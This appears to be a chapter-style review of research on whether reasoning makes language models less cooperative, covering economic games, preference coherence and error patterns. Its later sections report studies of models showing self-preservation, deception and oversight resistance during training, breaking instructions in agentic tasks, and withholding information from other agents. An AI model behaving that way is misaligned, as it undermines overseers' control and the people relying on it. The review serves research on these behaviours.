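A language model is a program that learns to predict text from huge amounts of it, and its developers then train it to give helpful answers. To make a reasoning model, developers usually take a model of this kind and reward it for correct answers to hard problems, so that it learns to write out a long chain of steps before it replies. In some models, the user can switch this thinking on or off. Researchers can put the same question to the versions with and without reasoning hundreds of times, clearing the memory after each answer. This is a much closer comparison than the Swedish twins allowed, since nobody can make a copy of a person like Ana that has lived the same life but reasons less.

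### Four pairs of models

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared four such pairs. (The title echoes Rand and colleagues' claim about people, which later experiments mostly failed to support.) Each model played each of several games 100 times, with no earlier rounds to learn from. In the public goods game, each of the four players had to contribute all 100 points or none. OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 games, and OpenAI's reasoning model, o1, in 20.

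| Without reasoning / with reasoning | Public goods: contributed | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperated | Dictator game: share given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 96 / 20 | 95 / 16 | 50% / 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 100 / 2 | 96 / 3 | 47% / 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 23 / 0 | 3 / 0 | 49% / 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off / on | 99 / 93 | 100 / 96 | 41% / 32% |

The reasoning version was less generous in all twelve comparisons, but some drops were slight. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell only from 99 to 93 in the public goods game. It is also the only model in the table compared with itself, with thinking switched off and on. Each of the other pairs consists of two separate models, which Li and Shirado assume share much of their training because their release dates were close.

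DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated even without reasoning, yet it gave away almost half its points in the dictator game. A model that only maximised its own score would have given nothing. DeepSeek-V3 may have recognised the prisoner's dilemma as a textbook problem and given the standard answer, which is to defect.

Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o itself reason more. When it had to write 15 steps before deciding, it contributed 33% of the time, and five or six steps produced most of the drop. Asking it to reconsider its first answer cut cooperation by 58%. Differences in training can't explain these results, because the model was the same throughout. But the instructions may have hinted at an answer. Telling the model to "consider the outcomes and respond again" just after it chose to contribute could suggest that its choice was wrong.

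In a repeated version, groups of four played ten rounds. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups earned 740. These seem to be the whole group's gains, since each contribution adds 100 points and four players can make at most 40 contributions in ten rounds. If so, the GPT-4o groups made about 39 of the 40 possible contributions and the o1 groups about seven. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o contributed less as the rounds went on.

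Li and Shirado suggest that GPT-4o's generosity came from training on human approval, much as Byrnes attributes language models' mildness partly to their imitation of people. They suggest the greed may come from reasoning techniques first developed for programs that beat people at poker, where one player can win only what another loses. They didn't test this explanation.

### When players can reward and punish

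Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave models a way to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every player had 20 tokens to keep or contribute, and the experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and shared it out. Players also chose between a group with sanctions and a group without. In the first, a player could spend one token to give another player one token or take away three.

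The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4 tokens on average. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which had no special training in reasoning, contributed 18.7, close to the 18.3 that people contributed in the experiment this one was based on. DeepSeek-V3, which almost never cooperated in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, was fairly cooperative here, with an average of 14.3.

OpenAI's o3-mini has low, medium and high reasoning settings. As the setting increased, its average contribution rose and its payoff fell. The third column below shows what the average player would earn if nobody used sanctions, which is 40 tokens plus 0.6 for every token contributed.

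| o3-mini's reasoning setting | Average contribution | Expected payoff without sanctions | Actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.28 | 45.6 | 43.7 |
| Medium | 11.07 | 46.6 | 41.5 |
| High | 12.57 | 47.5 | 37.0 |

Punishment probably accounts for the gap. Each punishment takes a total of four tokens from the two players involved, whereas a reward only moves a token from one to the other, and o3-mini used more punishments per reward at higher settings. At the high setting, players ended up with less than the 40 tokens they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues could afford only one run at that setting, so another run might give a different figure. Still, the pattern doesn't fit the idea that more reasoning simply produces more free-riding.

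### Whether free-riding served any goal

The prompts in both experiments gave the rules and requested a choice, but didn't specify a goal. Perhaps o1 interpreted the task as scoring as many points as possible, while GPT-4o interpreted it as acting as a decent person would. If so, reasoning changed how the model understood the task, but not necessarily what it valued. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found similar behaviour in two models when they reworded the game as a story, but that rewording doesn't establish what the player is trying to achieve.

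If o1 wanted points for itself, keeping them was correct in a single game, because it ends up with 50 more points than if it had contributed, whatever the others do. In a repeated game, the answer depends on how the others react. A player loses 50 points by contributing and gains 50 each time someone else contributes, so a contribution breaks even if it leads to one extra contribution from another player in a later round. GPT-4o did respond to how others behaved, so free-riding lost o1 points later, though the experiment doesn't show whether that loss exceeded 50 points.

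A single o1 player could not have matched the GPT-4o groups' earnings just by contributing, because it couldn't choose its partners. It also had less information to plan with than the students in Proto and colleagues' experiments. The students knew how likely another round was, while the models were told only that future interaction was uncertain. The low earnings of the o1 groups therefore show that o1's policy was bad for a group of players like itself, but not necessarily that each player reasoned badly.

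Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tested cooperation without a social dilemma. Ten copies of a model had tasks that required information held by other copies. Sending information carried no penalty, and the sender kept it too. The researchers instructed every agent to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue. OpenAI's o3 achieved 17% of the revenue possible with perfect play, while the less capable o3-mini achieved 50%. Across eight models, general capability had no clear link to performance.

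To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. When a program answered every request, o3 reached 95% of the optimum, so it could request the right information and use it. When the program made the requests and o3 only answered them, it reached 15%. They conclude that o3 and some other models were withholding information. But overload may be part of the explanation, because o3-mini answered 95% of requests in the ordinary version, yet its performance fell from 50% to 17% when the program made all the requests.

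To the extent that models withheld information, they weren't being instrumentally rational, because withholding reduced the group's revenue, which was the stated goal, and didn't increase the agent's own. It would make sense only for an agent that wanted to do better than the others. Paying a small bonus for sharing improved results for the models that had withheld information.

### Later models

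Developers have since replaced all the models in the 2025 experiments. Tests published in 2026 cover later models, though not the newest, and don't show a general decline in cooperation.

de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, had models play 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. The reasoning models Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated between 52% and 57% of the time, compared with 43% for GPT-4o and 57% for Claude 3.5. They were also very selective. They cooperated in 91% of rounds with a generous partner and 18% with an exploitative one.

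The newer models also made better use of the rules. In a variant called the harmony game, cooperating earns a player more whatever the partner does. The newer models always cooperated, while the older ones did so only about 60% of the time, apparently because they were trying to match their partners. The newer models still did better when de Melo and colleagues reduced their thinking, so part of the improvement probably came from training. The two generations differ in size, data and safety training as well as reasoning. The newer models also had to explain every choice, which the older ones didn't do in the main runs, and explaining a choice can change it.

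In the last round, cooperating cannot win anything from the partner later, so by Hume's test a player who values cooperation only as a means to future cooperation should defect. With generous partners, GPT-5.2 always defected in the last round and Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated. Gemini 3 cooperated if the partner had a good reputation.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) found a similar split among 25 models playing 38 games. The models had fairly similar scores for coordination and strategic depth, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Which company made a model explained more of this variation than the model's size or reasoning ability did. Cooperation rates fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over successive small OpenAI models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over successive Google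 models.

In the tenth and final round, Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time, whereas people in such games typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in most rounds through the ninth but never in the tenth. Affonso suggests that Claude treats cooperation as something like an end in itself, but acknowledges that Claude may not be applying the logic of the last round to these choices. Gemini's last-round behaviour differed between the two studies, so it seems to depend on the information the model has about its partner.

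Two of Affonso's comparisons are of the same model with and without thinking. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without thinking and 26.5% with it. The two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3% and 39.8% of the time. If reasoning itself made models selfish, these gaps should have been much larger.

Moral judgements also changed little. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five models 100 moral scenarios with thinking off (or, for Gemini, at its minimum) and then on. The verdict changed in 1% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and in 9% for Qwen3.5, the model that changed most. The models didn't all become more utilitarian. But some of them did little thinking even with it turned on. Claude used about 33 tokens per answer, a sentence or two, while Qwen3.5 used 2,639.

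The 2026 result closest to Weber's worry comes from *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, which tested models on 285 dilemmas in which they could prioritize protecting a particular subject over comparing the consequences. Several models did this less often when they thought for longer, though the effect didn't increase steadily in every model. Longer thinking might have replaced a principle with calculation, or it might have replaced a hasty response with a closer reading of the question.

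### Whether models have consistent preferences

An agent can treat everything else as a means to its goals only if those goals are fairly stable. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such goals in 23 models. They asked the models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. They then checked whether a single utility score for each outcome could predict the choices.

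The scores predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models were also less likely to have circular preferences, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The largest had them in fewer than 1% of the sets of three outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues sampled.

They also tested whether models value some states as means to others. They wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting states that could lead to either of two endings. Suppose one start has a 70% chance of the good ending and the other has a 20% chance. If a model rates the good ending at 10 and the bad one at 0, and values the starts only for where they lead, it should rate the starts at 7 and 2. They measured instrumentality by how far a model's ratings were from the closest ratings that fit this pattern. Larger models fit the pattern more closely. The effect disappeared when the probabilities were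 unrealistic, which suggests that the ratings reflected what the models had learned about how the world works.

This shows that models value *some* things as one would value a means. Ana would pass the same test, because she prefers to catch the Sunday bus so that she can see her father. A model with a purely instrumental attitude would value promises and people this way too, but the test wasn't designed to detect that.

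Other results are mixed. Larger models gave lower ratings to futures in which their own strong preferences had been reversed, as one would expect from the Gandhi's pill argument, although Mazeika and colleagues stress that this doesn't mean the models would resist such a change. But more capable models tended to dislike outcomes that gave them power through force, the opposite of what one would expect if greater capability made models ruthless.

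In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) doubt that these preferences are as coherent as they look. A model that would rather protect a forest than build a concert hall should also prefer protecting a larger forest to building the hall. They wrote 100 ladders of seven statements, each statement better than the one before, and compared every rung with 30 other outcomes. A model passed a comparison if it never chose a higher rung less often than a lower one.

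| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning made five of the six models more coherent and GLM-4.5 less so. Size didn't help in the same way, since GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4. The test is strict, because one small dip anywhere on a ladder counts as a failure. Most of the choices still followed the right general trend. With reasoning on, models were most consistent about life and species and least consistent about personal freedom and religion. Ajayi and colleagues think this difference may reflect disagreements in the models' training text.

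Picking a suitable means doesn't always require reasoning either. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes a test in which the long-term option's benefits sometimes came too late to be useful. Large models from the leading companies almost always chose correctly over periods of one to five years, while most small ones failed. But the Claude models seemed to use a rule of thumb that wouldn't work elsewhere.

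### How models fail

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked a different question: when a model goes wrong, is it steadily pursuing the wrong goal, or doing things that serve no goal at all? They gave it each task many times, usually at least 30, and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It runs from 0, when the model always makes the same mistake, to 1, when its mistakes have no consistent direction.

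Suppose a model writes code for the same test again and again, scoring 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

| How often it passes | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| Half the time | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 90% of the time | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

The most reliable model in this example also has the highest incoherence score. The score describes only a model's errors, so an agent that nearly always achieves its goal can still score high.

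Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors were more incoherent on tasks where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This is partly because models think longer about hard questions. But even on the same question, long attempts were more incoherent than short ones, though about as accurate.

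Long reasoning may be a symptom of confusion, just as people take longer to answer when they are unsure. Setting models to think for longer slightly reduced incoherence in all of them except Sonnet 4, which is hard to explain if longer thinking causes incoherence. Averaging several attempts also reduced incoherence, but an agent acting in the world often can't undo its first attempt and try again.

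Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors of both kinds. Their errors were less incoherent than smaller models' errors on easy questions, but about as incoherent or slightly more so on the hardest. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models grew, they improved faster at aiming for the right point than at moving towards it steadily.

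The paper also includes a survey that Jascha Sohl-Dickstein first published in 2023. One group of people ranked AI models, animals, well-known humans and organisations by intelligence, and a different group ranked them by how coherent their behaviour was. In every category, people judged the more intelligent ones to be less coherent.

The survey measures impressions, and an agent with many final ends may look incoherent to someone trying to describe it by a single goal. A worm that only looks for food is easy to describe that way. Ana is harder to describe because she visits her father, marks essays and does crosswords. Her behavior is still consistent with caring about all three. If cleverer creatures look less single-minded because they care about more things, the survey is slight evidence against the idea that intelligence reduces an agent to a few goals.

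The results of Mazeika and colleagues are compatible with those of Hägele and colleagues, because choosing between two short descriptions is much easier than carrying out a long task. A model might have well-ordered preferences but be unable to act on them for long, just as Elliot could give sensible answers in an interview and then fail to organise a working day. Neither paper shows that models have fewer final ends as they become more capable.

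### Seeking power and avoiding oversight

If instrumental convergence happens in language models, it seems likely to appear when training rewards them for reaching a goal. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson's *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) tested versions of the open model OLMo-3 saved while it was being trained on problems with checkable answers. Before this training, 25.0% of the model's responses showed behaviour such as self-preservation, deception or resistance to oversight. The figure rose to 46.1% around step 200, then fell to 11.8% by the end.

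Power-seeking was higher at step 200 than at the start of training but had fallen below its starting level by the end, so the apparent effect of learning to reason depends on when it is measured. Preliminary results for a larger version also showed a fall, from 35.5% to 22.4%. These results come from one family of models, and the early rise is still unexplained.

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models realistic computer tasks in which breaking an instruction would be useful. Across 1,680 trials, the models rarely broke the instruction. Two Gemini models accounted for 66.3% of the violations, and three of the tasks accounted for 84.9%. If such behaviour followed from capability alone, it should be spread more evenly among capable models.

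### What carries over to minds with emotions

Training a model to reason changes both how well it thinks and what its developers reward. This makes o1 more like a patient whose drug affects both thinking and motivation than like Ana on her first morning. Switching on thinking in a finished model is closer to Ana's case, because the model's training stays the same. Most comparisons of finished models with and without thinking found small effects on cooperation and moral judgement. The main exception is GPT-4o, whose instructions may have influenced its behaviour.

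Models from different companies with similar strategic skill can cooperate until the end or betray a partner as soon as it is safe, depending on how their developers trained them. So skill at choosing means doesn't determine whether an agent values cooperation for its own sake. This fits the evidence about psychopathy, which shows that people of similar intelligence differ greatly in their concern for others. The models' behavior doesn't show whether Ana would keep cooperating, since upbringing and attachment shaped her motives.

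Emotion is the hardest part of this question to apply to language models. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that when researchers induced something like sadness in models, the thinking models consistently gave more in the dictator game, as sad people tend to, while models without thinking responded less consistently. So reasoning doesn't necessarily weaken the influence of an emotional state on a choice. But a model may have learned from text how sad people behave without feeling anything itself, and these experiments can't distinguish this from actual sadness.

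de Melo and colleagues also showed models a picture of the partner's face after each round. Older models cooperated 55% of the time with partners whose expressions were cooperative and 44% with those whose expressions were competitive. In the newer models, this overall difference disappeared. They still used the faces to predict what the partner would do, and the expressions could affect their choices when other signs conflicted. An enhanced Ana might likewise rely less on a stranger's smile once she had seen how he behaved. That would be a change in how she judges people, and she could make it without caring any less about her father.

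The models also had little at stake. They couldn't spend their points, and their partners were strangers or scripts. Most games lasted 20 rounds or fewer, and the researchers then cleared the memory, so no attachment had time to form or fade. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) describes research in which models' personalities did drift over long conversations, and models that had moved further from their usual character complied more readily with harmful requests. This is perhaps the closest thing in a language model to value drift, but it comes from a long conversation and can happen without any improvement in reasoning.
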